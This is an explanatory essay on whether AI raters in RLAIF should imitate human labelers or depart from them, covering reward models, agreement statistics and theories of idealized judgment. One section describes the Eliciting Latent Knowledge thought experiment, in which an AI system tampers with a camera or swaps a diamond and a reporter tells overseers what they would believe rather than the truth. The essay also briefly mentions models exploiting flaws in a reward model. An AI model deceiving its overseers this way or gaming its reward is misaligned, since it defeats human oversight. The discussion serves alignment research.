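# Should AI feedback copy human raters or depart from them?

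## What is AI feedback, and what habits do human raters have?

AI feedback is the use of a language model to judge its own outputs or those of another language model. The judging model is called an AI rater (also "AI labeler" or "LLM judge"). It may pick the better of two answers, give a score, label the steps of a solution or write a critique. Developers use these judgments to train and test models, and paid human raters used to do much of this work. Human raters' judgments depend partly on habits that aren't explained by the quality of the answer alone. For instance, some raters are more lenient than others. Anyone who builds an AI rater has to decide whether it should copy such habits.

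*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compares how three qualified examiners and a panel of AI raters graded essays from a mock Thai bar examination held in early 2026. The examiners and AI raters received the same essays, along with the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer. One candidate reached the right conclusion on both parts of a company-law question and touched on good faith, but never cited Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that is decisive in the model answer. One examiner gave the essay 1 out of 10, while three AI raters (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

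The examiner and all three models noticed the missing section but disagreed about how much it mattered. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 with "unusable" reasoning, 5 to 6 with "acceptable" reasoning, and 7 to 8 with "good" reasoning. The regulation doesn't specify which category an answer with this particular gap belongs in, so either mark is defensible. The other two examiners gave 7 and 8, so the 1 can't be treated as "the human view", and a developer who wanted an AI rater to match the examiners would first have to decide which examiner to match.

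### From comparisons to a trained model

Human judgments shape language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. They then have models produce two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second reply.

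A pile of such comparisons is not yet something a model can train on. Developers turn it into a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until the numbers account for the raters' choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

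P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead for A predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

In the last stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model may learn to write answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model.

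The raters take no part in this last stage, but their habits still affect it. If they tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model has probably learned to give longer answers higher scores, and training will then make answers longer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the single score compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and even the interface the rater used.

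In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares the responses instead of a person. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a general-purpose language model instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and asked which response was better. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to the replies "1" and "2" as a graded label, such as 60% against 40%, instead of recording a single choice. Since the order of the candidates can sway the result, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They could also ask the model to reason in writing before it chose. They then trained a reward model on these labels, and the remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

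Lee and colleagues also tried training without a separate reward model. For each new answer, the AI rater assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the probability-weighted average of those scores is the reward. When developers use an AI rater only to test a finished model, no training follows its judgments, but the developers still face the question of whose habits the rater should have.

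### Four kinds of rating convention

A rating convention is a habit of human raters that the quality of the answer alone does not explain. These conventions can be sorted into four kinds: the unit raters judge, where they set the pass mark, their systematic biases, and their differences in taste or values.

The unit that raters judge can change the result. If one maths teacher marks only the final answer and another gives credit for each line, the same script can fail with the first and earn most of the marks with the second. Raters of language models face the same choice. Lambert calls comparing two whole answers "a convention, not a law", and developers can also collect a thumbs up or down on one answer, labels on particular words, or written critiques. Sometimes raters set the boundaries themselves. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, describes tasks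 in which annotators decide how many segments a text contains and where each begins. In such tasks, two people can disagree about the segments before either has judged their quality.

Two driving examiners may rank the same learners in the same order and still disagree about how many should pass, because one is stricter. Researchers who study exam marking call this strictness "severity", and AI raters differ in it a great deal. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The models' marks all correlated about equally well with the human marks (between 0.47 and 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

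AI raters do not lean in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, as a grader of answers about Korean fire-safety rules. In 10.8% of cases, GPT-4o rejected an answer that the human raters, two of the paper's authors, had accepted; the reverse happened in only 0.9%. It rejected some correct answers for not being specific enough. On hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found in *Rating the Raters* that nine models ranked nearly 6,000 online comments in much the same order as people did, but all nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human.

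Pairwise comparisons largely hide this convention. A strict and a lenient rater who rank answers alike always choose the same winner, and the Bradley–Terry scores contain no pass mark to copy. Strictness matters once a rater gives grades or pass/fail labels.

Systematic biases are different because they change the ratings of some answers and not others. A teacher who gives better marks for neat handwriting helps only the pupils who write neatly. A well-known bias among human graders is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of an essay raises its separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. AI raters also have biases, though not always the same ones as humans. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the candidates affected smaller models most. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their survey questions, most models became less likely to call a comment hateful,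 though the shift was statistically significant only for the four least capable models.

The remaining differences are of taste or value, and they can persist even when raters agree on every fact. Lambert shows students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. One is a neat rhyme about finding joy in a small bowl, and the other is a looser piece that plays on the fish's three-second memory. Under a forced choice (a format with no option to call a tie), the rater must still pick a winner. Values vary too. PRISM, the dataset behind the South African example above, records the preferences and backgrounds of 1,500 people in 75 countries so that researchers can study this variation instead of treating it as noise.

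A real disagreement between raters can look like harsh marking. The Thai examiner who gave a 1 averaged 1.3 on the three answers with the missing citation, while the other two examiners averaged 6.7 and 7.2. On the 12 essay answers outside the disputed group, the same examiner averaged 5.5, not far below the others' 6.3 and 6.1. General harshness would not produce that pattern. The examiner seems to hold a different view of what legal reasoning requires, so this disagreement belongs with differences of value.

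Sorting the habits matters because the case for copying them may differ between kinds. An exam board has a reason to keep its old pass mark, even if another would have worked as well, because employers compare this year's grades with last year's. There seems to be no similar reason to keep a preference for neat handwriting. On matters of taste, the developer may want to learn the rater's own reaction, which gives a human label an authority it lacks on questions of fact.

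### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually compare an AI rater with people by measuring the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Lee and colleagues call their version "AI labeler alignment", the share of pairs in which the AI and the human prefer the same item.

Two raters who each pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James defines it as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement rate and Pₑ is the rate expected if each rater kept the same overall share of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

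Suppose a person and an AI rater each pass or fail the same 100 answers.

| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Human fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 55 + 15 = 70 answers, so the agreement rate is 70%. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of the time, so they would agree 56% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32, which means that their agreement beyond chance is roughly a third of the maximum possible.

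Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking of raters. A useless rater that passed every answer would agree with this person 80% of the time, ten points more than the AI rater in the table, but its kappa would be 0. Being stricter than the person also limits the AI rater's kappa. The AI rater passes 60 answers and the person passes 80, so even if both ranked the answers identically, they could match on at most 80 of them, and kappa could not rise above about 0.55. We can't tell from either agreement or kappa which way the two raters differ, or who is right when they do.

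Human raters often disagree with each other, which makes them a modest benchmark for AI feedback. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, labelers who compared two summaries agreed 72% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion could therefore remove some of the disagreement, although people who talk may also simply defer to one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports similar agreement rates of 73% among the labelers who produced its training data and 77% among a separate group.

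AI raters can reach or exceed that range on tasks with clear criteria. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71 between an AI rater and six people when judging whether a response commits a specified violation. The fire-safety grader agreed with its human raters on 88.3% of answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74, but it was stricter than they were in nearly all of the disagreements.

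### Imitation and departure

Imitation means building an AI rater so that its labels match those people give, while departure means building it to judge by a standard that may contradict those labels. The two policies can produce identical labels on most answers, but they differ in how the developer handles a mismatch. Under imitation, the developer treats it as the AI rater's error and adjusts the rater until the labels match. If the rater is meant to depart from people's labels, either label could be wrong, and the developer needs some other way to find out which.

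Anyone who wants an AI rater to imitate humans has to choose which humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI rater's scores with those of two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' pooled ratings were reliable, so they were applying a different standard rather than answering at random. An AI rater that imitates one group well may therefore barely imitate the other.

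In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a long statement of the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. This is an example of departing from human raters, because the rankings are based on a written standard rather than on what a paid rater might have preferred. People wrote that standard, so the rankings still depend on human judgment.

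One system can both copy human raters and depart from them. According to Lee and colleagues, the first work on RLAIF, by Bai and others in 2022, trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. A developer can also make a single AI rater follow some human conventions and not others. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove from an AI grader's scores, and that asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the halo effect. An essay grader with both adjustments would take its pass mark from people but try to avoid the halo effect, a bias that people also have.

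## What are human judgments supposed to supply?

Whether an AI rater should copy a human label depends on why the developer wanted the label. A shop owner who asks an assistant to price new stock wants the prices the owner would have set, so the owner can change them at will. A house buyer who asks a surveyor whether the roof leaks should reject the surveyor's opinion only on better evidence. A town that holds a vote on a new park wants the residents to decide, so the council can't throw out the result just because it thinks they chose badly.

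Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds all three purposes in RLHF research and calls them extension, evidence and authority. Researchers rarely state which one they have in mind. The paper is mostly about human labelers, but each purpose also implies a rule for when an AI rater may contradict those labelers.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, labelers apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The designers would naturally ask them "Which best fits company policy?" and can check the answers against their own labels. An AI rater should then copy the designers. The labelers' answers matter only as a guide to what the designers would have said, so the AI rater may overrule a labeler whenever it predicts the designers' judgment better than the labeler does.

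OpenAI's work on InstructGPT partly fits this description. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers labeled some examples themselves and measured how often each applicant for the labeling work agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement for both flagging sensitive content and ranking answers. They also wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne quotes their statement that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But the same passage also names the labelers and OpenAI's customers as influences, so extension describes only part of the design.

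When a label serves as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. The dose is right or wrong whatever the labeler thinks, so an AI rater has no reason to reproduce a labeler's mistake. It should treat each label as informative but fallible, and overrule it when the other evidence is stronger.

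Even if an AI rater is more accurate than any one labeler, a developer may still need to side with several labelers who disagree with it. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that each is equally likely at the outset. A typical labeler picks the correct one 70% of the time, an AI rater picks it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If one labeler disagrees with the AI rater, the AI rater is right with probability (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%. If three labelers all disagree with it, that probability drops to about 41%, so the developer should side with the labelers.

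That calculation fails if the labelers all make the same mistake for the same reason. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, presumably without clicking them. The judgments of ten workers who don't click are hardly better evidence than the judgment of one, and an AI rater that opens the link can rightly overrule them all.

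Coyne classes this Anthropic project as evidence. The researchers let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, without considering how often the workers agreed with them. Agreement turned out to be only about 63%. That would be a poor result under extension, but it is harder to interpret under evidence because either the workers or the researchers could be wrong.

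The researchers also compared labels on about 320 pairs of responses. Their largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. The model may have learned the judgments the workers shared and averaged out their individual mistakes.

When labels are meant to show what a community thinks, an AI rater should copy the community's spread of views. Coyne asks whether it is offensive for a model to reproduce offensive words from popular music. If 60% of people find it offensive, the developer wants to learn that figure, and an AI rater's argument that nobody should be offended doesn't answer the question. The AI rater may overrule the labelers only when they are a poor guide to the community. If nearly all of them are under 30, for example, it could reweight their answers as pollsters do. Agreement among labelers is a poor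 check on quality here, because a divided community should produce divided labels.

In the authority model, a group of people settles a matter because of who they are, whether or not they know more than the designers. Coyne would use this model to decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the choice between answering and refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A random, representative group could act as a "mini-legislature" on such questions, though probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

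An AI rater doesn't gain the authority to make a group's decisions by predicting them accurately, just as a pollster who forecasts every election correctly has no right to appoint the winners. The AI rater could apply the group's decisions to new cases, as long as the group remained free to correct it. It could refuse a decision only if the group had exceeded its authority, for instance by calling something "harmful" that no reasonable reading of the word would cover.

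Few existing datasets have the authority that comes from representing the public. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT and described them as "clearly not representative" of the people who would use or be affected by its models. A developer who copies labels like these can't defend the choice as following public opinion.

### Which purposes can be combined?

Developers may want labels to serve more than one purpose, but Coyne argues that some combinations are incoherent. Authority and extension conflict outright, since a group can't represent the public once the designers have removed everyone who disagrees with them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a labeler who thinks company policy is mistaken about some harm has to follow either the policy or the facts.

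The exception is when designers only want to get the facts right. They should choose labelers who know the subject, even if those labelers often disagree with the designers. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

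Coyne's criticisms of particular projects are weaker than the general argument. OpenAI's researchers asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech, and Coyne regards this as part of the evidence model used in an extension design. The researchers could reply that they wanted labelers to notice harms they would miss themselves, which falls under the exception. But then they were wrong to mark applicants down for disagreeing with them about sensitive speech, because some of those applicants may have noticed such harms.

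Coyne also says the Anthropic researchers used a Slack channel to discuss hard cases with crowdworkers, which would have diluted the workers' independent judgment. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the channel existed to make sure pay was fair and to let workers report problems, so this example gives little support to the charge.

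A stronger complaint, made by Coyne, is that the instructions are vague. A labeler asked to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the standards of the community. OpenAI defined the three words at some length in its instructions, but for borderline cases it told labelers to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That invites personal preference, although the rest of the document was written to convey the researchers' standards. An AI rater later trained to match those labels will copy a mixture of the two.

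Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing a purpose for each. The company could decide the tone of its chatbot, a sample of the community could say what is offensive, and people with relevant knowledge could check the doses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives some evidence that separate questions are easier to answer consistently. Crowdworkers' agreement rate was 61.65% when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the answers are better, but separate labels would at least let a developer copy people on one question and depart from them on another.

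### What idealized judgment could mean

If an AI rater will overrule people, its developer needs some account of what better judgment would be. One answer is idealized judgment, the judgment a person would reach with enough knowledge, time and care, and without known biases. Philosophers have developed versions of this idea that would lead to quite different instructions for an AI rater.

The most demanding version is ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in a 1952 paper, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". On this theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a reference entry from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, is "omnipercipient" (roughly, able to imagine every relevant experience vividly), has no personal interest in the matter, and is dispassionate, consistent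 and otherwise normal. The facts must be nonmoral because a theory that explains wrongness would be circular if its observer already had to know which acts were wrong.

It is hard to see how a developer could build an AI rater on this basis, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same complaint about ideal observer theories in general. No such observer exists, so the AI rater would have to guess its reactions. The theory also suits some questions badly. A dispassionate observer with no personal interests seems a poor judge of which goldfish poem an ordinary reader would enjoy more.

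Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a version that stays closer to what the individual wants. A person's revealed preferences show in their behavior, while their informed preferences are what they would want if they were rational and informed. A crowdworker who chose the response with the dead link revealed a preference for it, but might well have chosen the other one after clicking. An AI rater that follows informed preferences would correct this error without overriding the worker's taste in poems.

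Gabriel gives several reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. People sometimes want things that harm them, or want to control or hurt others. People who have lived with hardship may ask for less than they deserve because they have learned to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align AI systems, and notes that a person may click a link without benefiting from it.

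Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so the developer has to estimate them by correcting people's actual choices. More information also won't change every preference that seems to need changing. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one. A rater who enjoys flattery may still choose the flattering answer after learning that it is flattery. To overrule that rater, the developer needs a view about what is good for people or what an assistant is for.

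People may not have a single set of informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values can change without becoming better informed. For example, someone may take up an art form to appreciate it more, and come to care about things that once seemed pointless. Neither their earlier nor their later values are simply better informed, so an AI rater designed to follow informed preferences would have no basis for choosing between them.

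Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, such as the standards of a good assistant. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Labelers usually won't use the responses themselves, and they often judge whether a response is helpful or harmless instead of saying what they want for themselves. OpenAI's labelers, for example, had to infer what the writer of each prompt intended. On this view, labelers' choices are data about a standard and can be wrong. If most labelers miss an antisemitic trope in a response, their agreement that the response is harmless is weak evidence that it is.

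A standard gives a developer a clearer reason to depart from human labels than a guess about what the labelers would have thought under better conditions, because the developer can explain how a label fails the standard. But someone still has to decide what the standard is, whether or not they write it down as a list of principles for the AI rater.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

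A developer who wants an AI rater to judge correctly may instead train it to predict human judgments, mistakes included. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difference with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

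To predict the video correctly in such a case, the system must somehow represent the tampering. To get at that information, the developers could add a "reporter", a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training because they give the same answers in the simple cases. One, the "direct translator", converts the system's information into human terms and gives the answer a person should believe. The other, the "human simulator", gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If the system later finds a way to fake the video that nobody can detect, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone and the human simulator will report that it is safe.

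Errors in the training labels make things worse. Suppose people mislabel 50 of 1,000 cases. A perfect human simulator would match all 1,000 labels, while a reporter that was always right would match only 950. Training that rewards matching would therefore favor the simulator. An AI rater trained to match human labels is likewise rewarded for repeating each human error.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible fix: rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope of ruling out the simulator. But a simulator could vary its answers without making them more truthful, by choosing at random among the situations that fit what a person can see.

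This argument is about what training could produce, and no experiment supports the diamond case. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find if the labels contained no errors. The distinction also matters less for some questions. If a developer wants to know whether a community finds a song lyric offensive, a good human simulator is what they need, because the question is about what people think.

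### Who decides what the ideal is?

A developer who overrules a labeler can always say that the labeler would have agreed, given more time and information, and nobody can check this because the better-informed labeler is hypothetical. The developer also decides which of the labeler's tendencies are biases and which are values. A dislike of blunt answers could be either, and a team that likes blunt answers may be quick to call it a bias. "Idealized judgment" could then mostly reflect what the designers already think.

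Gabriel argues that people hold a variety of reasonable beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument are unlikely to bring them all to one view. Even a company that built the true moral theory into its AI systems would therefore be imposing it on everyone who rejected it, and with powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer claims to follow independent experts or the public while keeping control of the outcome, and so appears to pass on responsibility for any harm. A developer could do the same with an AI rater by presenting the rater's verdicts as what people would really want.

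The usual reply is that imitation also requires choosing whom to copy. Gabriel asks who the moral experts are, whose behavior should go into the data, and whether to leave out plainly unethical people. An AI rater that perfectly copied the human raters in either project above would still reflect the designers' hiring decisions. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each. Over 96% of the text the labelers worked on was in English, and most comparisons received only one contractor's label. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers began choosing whom to keep.

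This reply shows that imitation isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that departure is just as safe. Human labelers can surprise the designers, as Anthropic's did when they disagreed with the researchers on more than a third of comparisons. An AI rater that aims at an ideal may never surprise its designers in this way if they also choose the ideal. But outsiders can read and criticize a published standard far more easily than they can examine the habits of 40 contractors.

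The objection matters most when people agree on the facts, still disagree about what a model should do, and will have to live with the result. It matters little when an AI rater rejects a dead link, since anyone can click the link to check. It also matters little for tone, where Coyne thinks a company has a fair claim to decide how its own product talks and can say openly that the preference is its own.

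For cases like these, Gabriel recommends looking for a fair way to choose principles. People might look for principles that different moral traditions share, ask what they would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or combine their views by something like a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. They allow that developers could sometimes avoid much of this negotiation by using norms that people would hypothetically agree on. But someone would have to work out what those norms are, and if the developer gives that job to an AI rater, the original worry applies again. To answer it, the developer would at some point have to ask the people themselves.

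## What happens when AI labels are tuned to match human labels?

One way to build an AI rater is to adjust it until its labels match people's as closely as possible. Lee and colleagues did this for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, writing helpful replies and writing harmless ones. They then trained some models on AI labels and others on human labels, and asked people to judge their outputs. Earlier work on RLAIF had mixed the two kinds of label, so it couldn't show how well AI labels would do alone.

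### Matching people's choices

The main AI rater was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model. To label a pair of summaries, the researchers prompted it twice. The first prompt asked it to discuss the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of each summary and explain which was better. The second repeated the first, added the model's explanation and asked for a choice. The researchers did this with the summaries in both orders and averaged the results, so if the model gave a summary a 70% chance of being better in one order and 50% in the other, the final label gave it 60%.

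To compare these labels with human ones, they rounded each label to a single choice and calculated the agreement rate:

AI labeler alignment = (1/D) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ]

Here D is the number of pairs, Pᵢⱼ is the probability the AI rater gave response j in pair i, and hᵢ is the response the person chose. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the person chose the response that the AI rater gave the higher probability, and 0 otherwise. This rounding makes a 51% preference count the same as a 99% preference, although a reward model learns a much larger gap in scores from the second.

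Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts on the summaries. With the best one, which combined detailed criteria with written reasoning, the AI's labels matched people's 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a short instruction. Agreement with the best prompts was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The size of the AI rater mattered more than the prompt. On summaries, agreement fell to 73.8% with a smaller version of PaLM 2 and to 62.7% with the smallest. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, the smallest version still picked the same position on 56% of pairs.

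Showing the AI rater worked examples often lowered its agreement with human raters. On summaries, with detailed criteria and no written reasoning, adding eight examples reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Examples also reduced agreement slightly on helpfulness and improved it only on harmlessness. The researchers suspect that the model already understood the other two tasks so well that the examples were a distraction. Averaging over 16 separate chains of reasoning also lowered agreement, to as little as 72.8%.

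The AI rater's 78.0% agreement with people may be lower than people's agreement with each other on the same summary pairs. The researchers cite 73–77% agreement between people for the same dataset, but the 78.0% covers only pairs on which the human labeler reported high confidence, and people probably agree with each other more often on those.

People preferred summaries from the RLAIF model, which was trained on these labels, to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. They preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time. For helpful replies, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. People rated 88% of RLAIF's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. A safe but useless reply counts as a success on that measure, so the result doesn't show that the RLAIF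 model was the better assistant overall.

### Does a closer match give a better model?

Lee and colleagues suggest that AI labels closer to human ones train better models. To test this, they trained two summarization models that differed only in the prompt used to generate their labels. The labels matched human labels 76.1% of the time with one prompt and 78.0% with the other. People preferred summaries from the model trained on the closer-matching labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

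Two models are very little evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. The prompts also differed in more than how closely their labels matched human ones. The better prompt spelled out what makes a good summary and made the AI rater reason first, which could have improved the labels in ways that agreement with one person's choice doesn't measure.

Other results in the same paper suggest that a closer match to human choices doesn't always produce summaries people like more. Of the two reward models, the one behind the less popular summaries was more accurate on human choices that neither had seen, at 77.9% against 74.2%. The smallest AI rater matched people on only 62.7% of pairs, about 15 points lower than the largest. Yet people preferred the model trained on the smallest rater's labels to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest, and the difference was not statistically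 significant.

Comparing human and AI labels gives a similar result. The middle columns below show the share of unseen human choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels | How people judged the final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | Preferred RLAIF to RLHF 52% of the time |
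| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | Rated 88% of RLAIF and 76% of RLHF replies harmless |

Training on human labels gave a more accurate reward model every time, but never a significantly better final model. One likely reason is that the unseen choices used to test accuracy came from the same datasets as the human training labels. A reward model can score well on such a test by learning those raters' habits, which may not match other people's preferences.

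People also judged the final models, so the experiment can't reveal a flaw that the evaluators share with the labelers. A preference for longer summaries may be one such flaw. The RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. When the researchers estimated the win rates over the baseline at equal length, they fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. Longer summaries may be better because they cover more of the post, but if people simply like length, both models could have won some comparisons without writing better summaries.

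### How much comes from a stronger labeler?

AI feedback might improve a model simply because the AI rater is more capable than the model it trains. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many developers at the time fine-tuned open models on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 to compare answers. The researchers asked whether it would be simpler to have GPT-4 write the fine-tuning answers.

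For the feedback method, the researchers fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the other 90%, and they trained the model on GPT-4's choices. For most models, this raised the win rate on a standard test by more than ten percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts worked as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the comparisons, the comparisons added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude supplied both.

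The test should have favored the feedback method, because the same model, with the same prompt, labeled the training comparisons and graded the final answers. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible answers, in which a strong teacher writes answers around the 80th percentile of quality and the model in training writes answers around the 40th. A rater can only choose between the answers it sees, so if the model never writes a very good answer, even perfectly accurate labels can't teach it to write one. The model then does better by copying the teacher.

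This experiment involved no human labels, so it doesn't directly test whether matching them more closely helps. But it shows that a large gain from AI feedback is weak evidence that the labels are good. Still, AI feedback can help even when the rater is no stronger than the model being trained. When Lee and colleagues had the smallest PaLM 2 score its own replies for helpfulness and trained it on those scores, people preferred the result to the starting model 66% of the time.

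Sharma and colleagues also warn against concluding that human comparisons are unnecessary. People may prefer a long, detailed answer that they would never have taken the time to write. Comparing answers is easier for people than writing one, but having a language model write an answer may cost less than having it read and compare two.

### Fitting an existing rater to people

Researchers have since found ways to fit an AI rater to human labels without retraining the whole model. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct the scores after the AI rater has given them. They assume that people's ratings depend on an underlying preference score, and that the AI rater works from a distorted version of it:

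AI score = β × human score + γ × features of the answer

People and the AI rater may respond differently to features such as length or bold text, and may draw the line between grades in different places. The researchers use a small set of human labels to estimate these differences, then work backwards from the AI score to the rating a person would probably give.

Suppose that an AI rater gives an answer a 40% chance of passing, that β is 1, and that people set their pass mark one unit lower on the model's scale. The corrected chance that a person would pass the answer is about 64%. If the answer is also long, and the AI rater scores answers of that length half a unit lower than people do, the chance rises to about 75%.

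With 20 to 320 human labels, this method brought the ratings of six AI raters closer to people's on two datasets. The version with no features achieved most of the improvement. That version can stretch the scale and move the grade boundaries but can't change which of two answers scores higher, so much of the original mismatch came from how the AI raters used the scale.

All six AI raters gave longer answers lower scores than people did, and the correction's feature terms would add those points back whether or not people are right to like length. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may come from human biases. They also note that if people and an AI rater share a preference, removing it from the AI rater would make its scores match people's less closely. Their method can fit an AI rater to any reference, but it doesn't determine which one a developer should use.

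A developer may instead want to imitate a single person. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either of two replies or neither. The researchers gave a language model up to eight of one annotator's past judgments and asked it to predict that person's next choice. In some versions, they added the person's spoken explanation of each judgment or a log of what the person had clicked and read.

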